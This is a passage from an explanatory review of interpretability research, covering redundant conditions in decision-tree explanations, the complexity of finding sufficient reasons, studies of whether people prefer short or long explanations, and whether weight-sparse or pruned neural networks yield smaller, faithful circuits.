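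These measures can conflict. A tree that tests age four times in a row uses fewer features than one that tests age and occupation once each, but its path is longer. In simulations, Lage and colleagues treated one measure as the true one and optimised another. The best tree by the true measure sometimes ranked far down by the optimised one. Measuring the right quantity on a small sample of cases could work better than measuring the wrong one exactly.

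The finding that different measures suited different datasets comes from one search per dataset, with a group of machine-learning researchers as participants. A different group or starting tree might have changed the result. In Lage and colleagues' pilot on Mechanical Turk, response times varied so much between people that the search would have been too expensive.

### Conditions that a decision did not need

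All these experiments treated the path through a tree as the explanation of its output. But a path can contain conditions that the decision did not need. Suppose a bank uses this tree, with one row for each path:

| Steady job | Deposit | Guarantor | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Not tested | Not tested | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | Not tested | Approve |
| Yes | No | Yes | Approve |
| Yes | No | No | Refuse |

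An applicant with a job, no deposit and a guarantor follows the third path. If we read the path as an explanation, the bank approved her because of all three facts, which makes it sound as if having no deposit helped her.

To find a shorter explanation, we can drop each condition in turn and check whether the tree could then refuse her:

- Without the condition on the deposit, she could follow the second or third path. Both lead to approval, so we can leave this condition out.
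- Without the condition on the job, she could follow the first path and be refused, so we have to keep it.
- Without the condition on the guarantor, she could follow the fourth path and be refused, so we have to keep this one too.

Her job and her guarantor are therefore a sufficient reason for the approval. The path has three conditions, but two are enough.

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) reports such redundant conditions in trees from textbooks, trees built by several learning algorithms, and even trees that another algorithm had made as small as possible without losing too much accuracy. One of these small trees predicts the result of a game of noughts and crosses from the final board. One of its paths tests five squares, but the crosses in two of them, the top-right and bottom-right corners, are enough to determine the prediction.

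A path can contain any number of redundant conditions. Suppose a bank approves anyone who meets at least one of ten conditions. Any tree for this policy has to test all ten before it can refuse someone. An applicant who passes only the last test has a path with ten conditions, but the last one is a sufficient reason by itself. If the policy had a hundred conditions, 99 of those on the path would be redundant. Rearranging the tree can't prevent this, because some test always has to come last.

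A path can also leave out reasons that matter to the applicant. Someone with no job, no deposit and no guarantor follows the first path, which gives only the lack of a job as the reason for refusal. But lacking both a deposit and a guarantor is also enough for refusal, so if this applicant finds a job and changes nothing else, the bank will refuse him again.

Izza and colleagues argue that decision trees should not be called interpretable if interpretability is judged by how short explanations are. Their proofs support this conditional claim, but they did not test whether people understand the shorter explanations better than full paths. A path has the advantage that a reader can check it by following one line through the tree. To check that a job and a guarantor are enough for approval, the reader has to follow two paths and see that both end in approval.

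Designers can have both, because a program can remove the redundant conditions after training. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) gives a test for whether a path contains any, and the test's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. The bank could then show the path to an employee who audits the model and the shorter reason to the applicant.

### Rules that depend on earlier rules

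Trees can give explanations that are too long. Explanations from ordered rule lists, such as the one for stroke risk, can look shorter than they are. The tenth rule in a list may have only two conditions, but it decides a case only if the first nine do not apply.

A sufficient reason for the tenth rule's decision doesn't have to include the nine earlier rules in full. Suppose each rule has two conditions. One failed condition is enough to rule out a rule, so the reason needs at most 2 + 9 = 11 conditions, two from the tenth rule and one from each earlier rule. If six of the earlier rules lead to the same decision as the tenth, we don't have to rule them out, since the outcome would be the same if one of them applied. Only three rules then remain to exclude, so the reason needs at most 2 + 3 = 5 conditions.

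Most of those conditions are negative, such as "does not have a deposit". Piltaver and colleagues found that people took longer and made more mistakes when they checked negated statements against a tree, and that negation had a larger effect than the number of leaves or the question depth. This suggests that an explanation with many negative conditions may be harder to follow than its number of conditions implies, although their respondents were not using rule lists.

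An unordered rule set can avoid this dependence. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, Lakkaraju and others argue that rule sets are easier to interpret than ordered lists because a person can read each rule separately. Lage and colleagues describe a user study by Lakkaraju's group in which people described a model's decisions faster and more accurately from a rule set than from an ordered list.

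This works only if rules with different outcomes don't apply to the same case. If one rule approves people with a deposit and another refuses people without a job, an applicant with a deposit and no job matches both. The bank then needs a way to settle the conflict, such as giving one rule priority, and the explanation has to mention it. A designer can prevent such conflicts by adding conditions, but this makes the rules longer. Fürnkranz and colleagues also question whether people find longer rules less plausible, which is a separate matter from whether people can apply them.

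### Finding the smallest reason

Dropping conditions one at a time gives a reason that we can't shorten any further, but a different order of removal might give a shorter one. For the applicant with no job, no deposit and no guarantor, if we drop "no job" first, we have to keep both "no deposit" and "no guarantor". If we drop "no deposit" first, we can also drop "no guarantor", which leaves only "no job".

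We can find the smallest reason for his rejection by listing the paths in the tree that lead to approval. He fails the first of the two paths on his job and deposit, and the second on his job and guarantor. A sufficient reason has to include at least one feature from each pair. His job is in both pairs, so it is a sufficient reason by itself.

Finding a smallest sufficient reason for a decision tree is easy with two paths. With thousands of paths, we have to find the smallest set of features that includes at least one from every group. Izza and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it quickly in all cases. Their method instead finds a reason from which no feature can be removed, though a smaller one may exist. This takes negligible time in practice.

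For linear models, the smallest reason is easy to find. Take the applicant who scored 50 when she needed 60, and suppose that the bank accepts ages up to 80, incomes up to 100,000 dollars, balances up to 20,000 and debts of zero or more. We calculate how much each feature could raise her score if it took its most favourable value:

| Feature | Current value | Most favourable value | Possible gain in points |
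| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balance | 4,000 | 20,000 | 16 |
| Age | 32 | 80 | 12 |
| Income | 50,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Debt | 18,000 | 0 | 9 |

The refusal is certain if the features we leave free can't add 10 points in total. We therefore fix the features with the largest gains first. After we fix balance and age, the other two could still add 19 points. After we also fix income, debt could add only 9, so balance, age and income form the same sufficient reason as before. No two features would be enough, because the other two could always add at least 19 points.

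Neural networks are harder to explain than trees, because even checking a proposed reason can be difficult. We have to be sure that no combination of values for the remaining features changes the output. If 30 yes-or-no features remain, there are more than a billion combinations, and a network has no short list of paths to check instead.

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues studied models with yes-or-no features. They proved that a computer can find a smallest sufficient reason for a linear classifier in polynomial time, so the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For decision trees, deciding whether a reason of a given size exists is NP-complete. For neural networks, the same question is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class that computer scientists believe contains harder problems.

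These results are about the hardest cases, so a particular tree or network may be much easier. The ranking of models also differs from the one in the experiment by Slack and colleagues, where people simulated trees more accurately than logistic regressions. A person can follow a path in a tree without knowing the smallest reason for the outcome. For a linear model, a computer can find the smallest reason even when a person would get the arithmetic wrong.

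## Do people prefer shorter explanations?

The experiments on rule sets and trees measured how quickly and accurately people could use them, but an explanation that is easy to use can still be unconvincing.

Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish comprehensibility from plausibility. They judge a model's comprehensibility by the mistakes people make when applying it. One model is more plausible than another if people are more likely to accept it. "Tomorrow will be about as warm as today" is easy to apply and agrees with experience, but few people would accept it as the explanation for a weather forecast.

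They argue that a longer explanation can be harder to apply but more plausible. Looking for trunks is enough to pick out the elephants in a zoo. A description that adds tusks, big ears and thick grey skin takes longer to check, but it gives a much better idea of what an elephant is.

### An experiment on rule length

To test whether people prefer short rules, Fürnkranz and colleagues used learning algorithms to produce 158 pairs of rules. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule with the same conclusion, and in most pairs the two were about equally accurate and covered a similar number of cases. In one pair, the short rule was that a mushroom is edible if it smells of anise. The long rule was that it is edible if it has broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, one ring and brown spores.

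The participants were 258 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, who did the task online for pay. They made 1,002 judgments, each on a five-point scale from a strong preference for one rule to a strong preference for the other. They could look up unfamiliar terms but did not have to check whether the rules were true.

Kendall's τ, a correlation between rankings, shows how preference varied with length. It is positive if people tended to favour the longer rule and negative if they tended to favour the shorter one:

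| Topic | Rule pairs | Judgments | τ | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a mushroom is poisonous | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | < 0.001 |
| Quality of life in a city | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Traffic accidents in a country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Ratings of a film | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.84 |

People preferred longer rules for mushrooms and cities, and length made no detectable difference for traffic and films. The mushroom result depends on only ten pairs of rules, so a few odd pairs could account for much of it. The analysis also treated all judgments as independent, although each person made about four on average, so the p-values are probably too low. Even so, people showed no preference for shorter rules on any of the four topics.

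### The conjunction fallacy

People may favour longer rules because of a well-known mistake about probability. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda, who is 31, single and outspoken, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked participants whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

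That answer cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. If 5% of women like Linda are bank tellers and four fifths of those are feminists, then 4% are feminist bank tellers. The probability that A and B are both true is never higher than the probability of A alone. Choosing the combination as more likely is called the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people make this mistake because they judge by resemblance, and Linda sounds more like a feminist than a bank teller.

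Some people may also misread "and" in a rule. An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other. Anyone who reads a rule this way will think each extra condition brings in more cases, when it actually excludes some.

Fürnkranz and colleagues tested for this misreading by repeating the mushroom and city experiments with new participants and a harder entry quiz. Some quiz questions paired an ordinary rule with one whose conditions could not all be true at once, and people had to prefer the ordinary rule. Among people who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (τ = −0.03, p = 0.62). For mushrooms, τ fell from 0.37 to 0.28, a drop that could be due to chance, and the preference remained significant (p < 0.001).

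So misreading "and" cannot be the only reason people preferred longer rules about mushrooms. It may be the reason they preferred longer rules about cities, but the harder quiz also changed who took part. The share of people who failed rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms. Those who passed may have been more careful in general, or the quiz may have taught them to look for faults in long rules.

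The quiz also could not rule out judgment by resemblance, because many people with statistical training know what "and" means and still give the wrong answer about Linda.

Preferring a longer rule is not always a fallacy, however. In the Linda problem, the extra detail is part of the claim whose probability people judge, whereas in a rule it is part of the "if", and narrowing the "if" can make the conclusion more or less likely. Of 995 English-language films in the data, 518 had bad ratings, or 52%. Of the 55 released in 2010, 29 had bad ratings, or 53%. The rule that includes the release year covers far fewer films but is right slightly more often.

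When Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people these numbers for each film rule, participants favoured the rule with the higher percentage (τ = 0.24, p < 0.001), but the number of films behind it had no significant effect. The number should have mattered, because 53% of 55 films is a much less reliable estimate than 52% of 995. Longer rules tend to have higher percentages based on fewer cases, so showing both numbers may lead people to prefer longer rules.

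The relevance of the conditions also matters. Other participants rated how relevant each property or condition was to the outcome, and people tended to prefer the rule whose most relevant condition was rated higher (τ = 0.27 for mushrooms and 0.31 for cities). For mushrooms, the average relevance of a rule's properties had a slightly negative correlation with preference. One relevant condition may therefore be enough to make a rule convincing, and a longer rule has more chances to include one.

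### Three features or six

Ramon and colleagues studied explanations using conjoint analysis, a method companies can use to study their products. People repeatedly choose between two options that differ in several ways at once, and researchers work out how much each difference affected the choices. In this study, the options were explanations of why someone had seen an advertisement or had a loan approved or refused. Each pair had one explanation with three features and one with six.

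The first study had 216 respondents, who each made six choices about advertisements and six about refused loans. The second had 960 respondents, split into four groups. Two groups considered small loans for laptops and two considered mortgages. For each type of loan, one group saw approvals and the other saw refusals.

The analysis gives each option a score called a part-worth. If two explanations differ only in length, and d is the part-worth of six features minus that of three, the probability of choosing six is

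eᵈ / (1 + eᵈ)

For advertisements, the part-worths were 0.324 and −0.324, so d is 0.648 and the probability is 66%. The same conversion for all six settings gives these results for an average respondent:

| Decision explained | Respondents | Probability of choosing six features | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertisement | 216 | 66% | 58% to 72% |
| Loan refused, first study | 216 | 72% | 65% to 78% |
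| Laptop loan approved | 241 | 68% | 58% to 76% |
| Mortgage approved | 242 | 67% | 54% to 76% |
| Laptop loan refused | 233 | 52% | 44% to 59% |
| Mortgage refused | 244 | 64% | 56% to 71% |

People preferred six features in every setting except refused laptop loans, where there was no clear preference. The reason is unknown. The refused loans in the first study produced the strongest preference for six, so the exception can't be explained simply by people wanting a short answer when the news is bad.

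Respondents were choosing for someone else. A typical question described a fictional consumer called Vero and asked which explanation they would prefer if they were Vero. Ramon and colleagues reason that people tend to assume others share their tastes, but acknowledge that choices for a third person may differ from choices about one's own loan. The study also tested only two lengths, both below Miller's limit of seven, so the results would look the same whether the most popular length was five features or fifteen.

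Grouping features into broader categories can also shorten an explanation. In the studies, people preferred categories such as "sports websites" to the names of individual sites when the explanation was for an advertisement, but they preferred the specific features for every kind of loan decision. A counterfactual is often the shortest explanation available. People liked counterfactuals less than lists of important features when the bank had approved the loan, and about as much when it had refused.

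### More detail, up to a point

*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) measured what people learned from explanations of different lengths. The 17 participants listened to songs that a program had chosen for them and read explanations of the choices on paper. The explanations varied in soundness, which is how truthfully each part describes the program, and completeness, which is how much of the program they describe. Soundness is close to faithfulness, the term used in earlier sections.

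Of the four versions of the explanations, one was high on both qualities, one was medium on both, and the other two were each high on one and low on the other. The least sound version also gave the simplest description of how the program picked songs. The program combined 100 decision trees, but this version presented them as a single test of one feature, such as tempo.

The researchers scored each person's understanding as the number of correct statements they made about the program minus the number of incorrect ones. Three of the four highest scores came from people with the fullest version, and most people with the medium version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium version to do best, because the fullest version might overwhelm people. People who received the least sound version found it more mentally demanding and lost trust in it, although it had the least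 to read about each song.

The study is small, with only four or five people per version. The scoring may also favour longer explanations, because people who have read more true statements have more of them to repeat. But only people with the fullest version could correctly describe how the program selected songs, so they seem to have learned something the others missed.

The answer is different for much longer explanations. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studied explanations that list the objects, or "concepts", in a photo with a weight for each. For example, a bed adds 4.2 points to the score for "bedroom" and a coffee table subtracts 1.5. The study divided 125 participants from Mechanical Turk into groups. Three of the groups saw lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they could find in each photo. The computer then added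 up the weights for each of four types of scene and predicted the one with the highest total.

Afterwards, participants chose their preferred length from five options. They saw a chart of how often explanations of each length gave the same answer as the model:

| Concepts in the explanation | Median time per photo | Concepts found, of those present | Correct predictions | Preferred by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
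| 4 | – | – | – | 12% |
| 8 | 17 seconds | 72% | 65% | 28% |
| 16 | 28 seconds | 61% | 63% | 33% |
| 32 | 46 seconds | 57% | 64% | 21% |
| 64 | – | – | – | 6% |

Few people chose the shortest or longest list. Some commented that fewer concepts are better, while others chose 32 because it was more often correct, or 16 because adding more helped little. They were weighing length against accuracy, so the table does not show which length they would prefer if all the lists were equally accurate. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts in an explanation, but the methods they examined use hundreds.

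### One cause or two

The best-known evidence that people prefer simple explanations comes from psychology. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) told students about an alien called Treda, who has sore minttels (an invented body part) and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the soreness, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. When asked for the most satisfying explanation, 96% of the students who weren't told how common the diseases were chose Tritchet's syndrome alone over a combination of diseases.

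Many of the students had good reason to choose one disease, because it was more likely. If each disease affects 50 of the planet's 750 aliens, independently of the others, the chance of having Tritchet's syndrome is 1 in 15, while the chance of having both Morad's disease and a Humel infection is 1 in 225. When the students explained their choice, 39% said one disease was more likely, another 39% said it was enough to account for both symptoms, and 17% appealed to simplicity.

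In later experiments, Lombrozo told people how common the diseases were. People needed disproportionately strong evidence before they favoured two diseases over one, so they were not just calculating probabilities. They could overcome this preference for a single disease when the information left no doubt that the two-disease explanation was more likely.

Ramon and colleagues cite this research as evidence that people find simple explanations better and more likely to be true. But Lombrozo counted the causes we have to assume for an explanation to hold. We don't know whether Treda has a Humel infection, and each disease we add is one more thing that could be false. The features in a loan explanation are facts on file, so adding the applicant's debt to a list that already includes her balance doesn't make the explanation less likely to be true. People who prefer a diagnosis with one disease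 to a diagnosis with two can therefore still prefer a loan explanation with six features to one with three.

### Does prior knowledge decide the preference?

People may want longer explanations for subjects they know well and shorter ones for subjects they don't. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe three earlier studies that support this idea.

In 1993, Kononenko reported that doctors rejected a decision-tree program's rules as too short. They preferred explanations from a naive Bayes classifier, which adds up a separate weight for each fact about the patient. These explanations listed every fact, divided into those for and those against the diagnosis. The two kinds of explanation also differed in format, so the doctors may have liked seeing the evidence on both sides as much as the extra length. In a later study by Gamberger and Lavrač, medical experts found rules more plausible when they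 came with supporting facts that the rules did not use.

Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 100 students to compare models of two datasets, one about labour agreements, which the researchers expected the students to know something about, and one about prescribing contact lenses, which they expected to be unfamiliar. The students considered larger models easier to understand for labour agreements and smaller ones easier for contact lenses.

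This fits the suggestion well, but two datasets can differ in many ways besides familiarity. The alien diseases fit too, since nobody knew anything about them and nearly everybody chose the simpler explanation. The rule-length experiment doesn't fit, because the preference for longer rules was strongest for mushrooms and absent for films, even though most people know far more about films.

People's preference for simple explanations can also change when their knowledge probably hasn't. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults compared a simple explanation with a complex one. They strongly preferred one cause to two when explaining two independent effects, but only modestly when the two causes were both needed to produce a single effect. Under a third causal structure, they preferred the complex explanation.

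A better account may be that people judge each extra item by what it adds. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019) point out in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* that simple explanations are usually more probable before we look at the data, but complex ones often fit the data better. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* suggests that people may treat an explanation as an argument, and that several arguments can make a stronger case than one. On this view, people would dislike extra assumptions, such as a second disease, but welcome extra evidence, such as a second reason for refusing a loan.

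This could also explain why length made no difference for traffic. One rule predicted a low risk of accidents for Serbo-Croatian-speaking countries on a list of states and territories established in 2006. Few readers would count either condition as a reason. Prior knowledge may then matter indirectly, because someone who knows nothing about contact lenses cannot tell which conditions are relevant.

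No study has tested this account against the simpler one about familiarity. To do so, researchers would have to measure what each participant knows instead of assuming it from the topic. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI (2025)* offers a questionnaire that could help, since it measures how well an audience understands each individual feature.

### Why preference is weak evidence of understanding

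People's preferences matter in practice because a doctor who rejects a rule as too short will not use it, even if she could apply it quickly. But these preferences don't measure how well people understand an explanation.

In the study of concepts in photos, 28% of participants preferred 8 concepts and 21% preferred 32, but predictions were about equally accurate with either. The longer list mainly slowed people down, as longer rule sets did in the experiments on aliens' food and medicine. In the rule-length experiment, some participants may have preferred longer rules because they misread them. Ramon and colleagues did not measure understanding, so we don't know whether people learn more from six features than from three.

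People can even prefer an explanation because it includes something irrelevant. In the loan example from the first section, the applicant's age, income and balance were a sufficient reason for the refusal. If the bank added that she owes 18,000 dollars, which is true and sounds relevant, she might well find the longer explanation more convincing. She might also conclude that paying off the debt would get her the loan, but it would raise her score only to 59, one point short of approval.

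## Are sparse neural networks easier to interpret?

The people in the experiments described so far could read the whole model, whether it was a formula, a set of rules or a tree. Nobody can read a neural network's millions of weights that way, but many researchers still try to make these networks easier to understand by making them sparse.

### What can be sparse in a network

A neural network is made of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes on a number called its activation. Suppose a layer has 1,000 units with 1,000 weights each.

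Suppose a layer has 1,000 units with 1,000 inputs each. If we set 99% of the weights to zero, each unit has about ten inputs left, but all 1,000 units can be active at once. If we instead keep all the weights and let only the ten strongest units pass on their activations, each of those ten still has 1,000 inputs. Either way, the active units can have about 10,000 non-zero weights in total. Sparse weights make it easy to trace one unit's inputs, while sparse activations leave fewer units to trace.

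A network can also be sparse only in its final layer. Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced the final layer of trained networks with a sparse linear model. The networks stayed accurate, and people found the decisions easier to interpret. The linear model's features are the units below it, so a reader gets a short list of units but doesn't learn how the network computes them.

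Evidence about one kind of sparsity doesn't carry over to another, as early studies of pruning (removing weights from a trained network) show. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, by Filan and colleagues (2020), reports that the units in small pruned networks form groups, with strong connections within each group and weak ones between groups. But pruning didn't make the units easier to interpret. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) counted the units in an image classifier that respond to a recognisable concept, and the number stayed the same until they had removed more than 90% of the weights. In *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, Von Rad and Seuffert (2024) found a correlation of only 0.09 between the share of weights removed and a score for how predictable the units are.

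More recent work relies on circuits and sparse autoencoders. A circuit is a small set of a network's parts that can reproduce one of its behaviours after we switch off the rest. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a long list.

### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the model and set the others to zero. They gradually lowered the fraction of weights they kept, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

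They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The parts of a circuit are its nodes, which here are single units and the channels through which layers read and write. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. To find a circuit, they:

1. Gave every node an on/off switch. A node that is off always has its average activation, so it carries no information about the input.
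2. Trained the switches to keep the model's answers right with as few nodes as possible.
3. Took the smallest circuit that reached a set loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.
4. Counted the edges between the remaining nodes.

The sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of dense models that were equally good at predicting code. Switching off only a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on the task, so the model needed them.

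Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", so they also tried to understand three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another activates positively for a double mark and negatively for a single one. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, uses the first unit to find the mark and copies its type from the second.

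Another circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a mistake before seeing it is good evidence of understanding. But the researchers had chosen the three circuits for their apparent simplicity, and nobody outside the team tried to use them.

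Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of the same ability. Making a model wider without adding non-zero weights improved both its predictions and its circuits, but the method was hard to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists both the extra computation and the difficulty of scaling as problems.

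### Are the small circuits real?

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories, counting nodes instead of edges. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, recognising questions, only some sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller.

The same search could also find circuits for behaviour the model didn't have. In one task, the model had to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name. Drori changed the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, a nonsensical task. The search still found a circuit with over 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes, compared with about ten for the real task.

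In another task, sentences contain two names, and the model has to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences where one name was male and the other female. A circuit can get these right by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. When both names had the same gender, the original model gave the right answer an average probability of 81%, so it must have been using the first name. Many of the circuits gave the right answer almost no probability on those sentences. Although they were small and accurate on the sentences used to find them, they didn't work the way the model does.

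One cause is layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations to a standard size. When most nodes are off, the activations shrink, and the rescaling amplifies the few that remain. These nodes can then appear to perform a computation that the full model spreads over many. Preventing this made the circuits much larger. Drori concludes that the search is flawed, not that training with sparse weights is a bad idea.

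Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested individual weights instead of circuits. They set each weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if, on new text, keeping the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, and keeping it only elsewhere recovered at most 25%.

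In the sparse code model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the non-zero weights reliably passed. Two of Drori's models allow a fairer comparison because they have the same architecture. In the sparse one, 9.6% of the non-zero weights passed, compared with 1.5% in the dense one. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero, so it has about 20 non-zero weights for every 1,000 in the dense model. About 18 of those 20 don't pass, compared with 985 of the dense model's 1,000. The sparse model therefore has far fewer unexplained weights, although most of its non-zero weights are still unexplained.

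### Pruning a trained vision transformer

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, tested whether pruning gives the same benefit with far fewer resources. The main model was DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts photos into 1,000 classes. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of its weights, mostly with Wanda, which removes the weights with the smallest product of size and input activation. Zhang then trained the pruned models further to recover some accuracy.

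Zhang measured how modular the weights are by dividing the units into groups and adding up the share of each group's connections that leave the group. The modularity gap is how much lower this total is than in copies with shuffled weights. It rose from 0.27 to 0.54 at 70% sparsity and to 1.03 at 90%. At 70%, the gap was only 0.33 when the shuffled copies kept the zeros in place, so most of the increase came from which weights were missing.

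Zhang also extracted circuits for 100 classes. A class circuit is a set of nodes that reproduces the model's decisions about whether a photo belongs to one class, such as "American alligator". Three precautions made the comparison fairer:

- The circuits had to reproduce each model's own decisions, including its mistakes, instead of the correct labels.
- A limit on layer normalisation prevented the amplification that Drori described.
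- Zhang cut the circuits for each class down to the smallest size that matched their models equally well, since a circuit can also be smaller because it is less accurate.

The original model's circuits contained an average of 15.0% of its 74,160 nodes. On average, the circuits of the four models pruned with Wanda were larger by 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points, or about 420 to 620 nodes. All four differences were statistically significant, though about a third of the classes had smaller circuits after pruning. The circuits of different classes also overlapped at least as much as before.

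Large circuits could be full of irrelevant nodes, so Zhang checked whether they contained what the model needs to recognize each class. Pruning without further training cut accuracy on alligators from 92% to 48%, and restoring the removed weights inside the alligator circuit brought it back to 92%. Over all classes, restoring weights inside a class's circuit undid 93% of the damage from pruning with Wanda, measured by the probability the model assigned to that class. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

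### Counting weights instead of nodes

Pruning would have looked very successful if Zhang had counted weights, because the pruned models' circuits contained about three times fewer weights at 70% sparsity and nine times fewer at 90%.

We can reproduce these numbers without assuming that the decisions became simpler. The original circuits hold 22.8% of the model's weights. After 70% pruning, the circuits hold 24.2% of the surviving weights, or 0.242 × 30% = 7.3% of the original model's weights, which is 3.1 times fewer than before pruning. After 90% pruning, they hold 24.9% of the surviving weights, or 2.5% of the original model's weights, which is 9.2 times fewer than before pruning. The circuits lost weights because the whole model did, and their share of the remaining weights rose slightly.

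The same arithmetic affects edge counts. Suppose a circuit in a dense network connects all ten units in one layer to all ten in the next, giving 100 edges. In a network with only 1% of the possible edges, a circuit with 25 units in each layer would have about six. It has 16 times fewer edges but two and a half times as many nodes. A 16-fold drop in edges, like the one Gao and colleagues found, therefore doesn't by itself mean that a circuit has fewer nodes.

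Whether it is better to count nodes or edges depends on what a reader wants to do. A reader has to examine every node to learn what each part stands for, and follow every edge to trace how the parts affect each other. Counting edges is therefore reasonable, but a network with fewer edges doesn't necessarily have fewer concepts to understand.

Neither count measures whether the parts still do the same job. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) removed 30% of certain units from GPT-2, a small language model, without retraining it. All 26 attention heads in a known circuit for choosing between two names were intact, but the model's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, and the heads that copy a name were copying the wrong one.

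### Why the control needs the same training

Researchers usually train a pruned model further to repair it, and this changes the model even if they haven't pruned anything. Zhang therefore gave an unpruned copy the same extra training:

| Measure | Original | Extra training only | 70% pruned, extra training | 90% pruned, extra training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
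| How well units distinguish their class (0.5 is chance) | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Advantage of attribution maps over random ones | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Units were less specific to their class in the 70% pruned model than in the original (0.791 versus 0.853), but the control shows that the extra training caused the drop and pruning reversed a little of it. The extra training also increased the share of nodes in circuits by 0.24 percentage points, and pruning to 70% increased it by another 0.58. The modularity gap didn't change with extra training, so its increase in the pruned model came from pruning.

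The last row concerns local explanations directly. A common way to test a pixel attribution map is to delete pixels in the map's order of importance. The map scores better if the model loses confidence quickly. Maps for pruned models scored better on this test, but these models also lost confidence quickly when Zhang deleted pixels in random order. For the 90% pruned model, deleting pixels in the map's order was barely better than deleting them at random.

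### What could explain the different results

The two experiments differ in several ways:

| Difference | Gao and colleagues | Zhang | Evidence on whether it matters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When the model becomes sparse | During training | After training | Indirect, from language models |
| Type of data | Python code | Photos | Untested |
| What they count | Edges | Nodes | Partial, from Drori |
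| Weights removed | Up to 99.9% | 70% or 90% | Untested for class circuits above 90% |

Drori's results suggest that counting edges isn't the whole explanation, since sparse training also reduced the number of nodes on two tasks. But this evidence comes from the flawed search, and Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, which usually gives smaller circuits than setting them to their average values.

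Zhang hypothesises that the timing of sparsity matters, because a model that trains with few weights can organise its computation around them, while pruning removes weights from a computation that is already organised. The direct test would be to train the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start and extract its class circuits, which Zhang lists as still to do. The language studies also don't include the reverse test, which would be to prune a trained language model, retrain it and compare its circuits by nodes.

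Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained finished language models further, with a penalty on the number of connections that attention makes between words. They increased the penalty only while the model's loss stayed near its original level. A model with 7 billion parameters kept 0.44% of these connections and most of its performance. Circuits needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges. A model can therefore become simpler after its main training, in nodes as well as edges, if further training lets it reorganise. However, the researchers made attention sparse rather than the model's weights.

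*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each table of weights W as a product of two sparse tables, A × B. Each column of A, with the matching row of B, defines a new unit that reads a few numbers and writes to a few others. Replacing a single layer this way required no retraining, but replacing all the main weight tables in GPT-2 required a short round of training to restore its performance. The resulting model predicted text as well as a model trained with sparse weights from the start that had the same number of non-zero weights, and it used less than 1% of the training text. On two tasks, its circuits were about as small as the sparse-trained model's. On the other two, removing the sparse-trained model's circuits had little or no effect on that model's answers, so those circuits didn't capture what it relied on.

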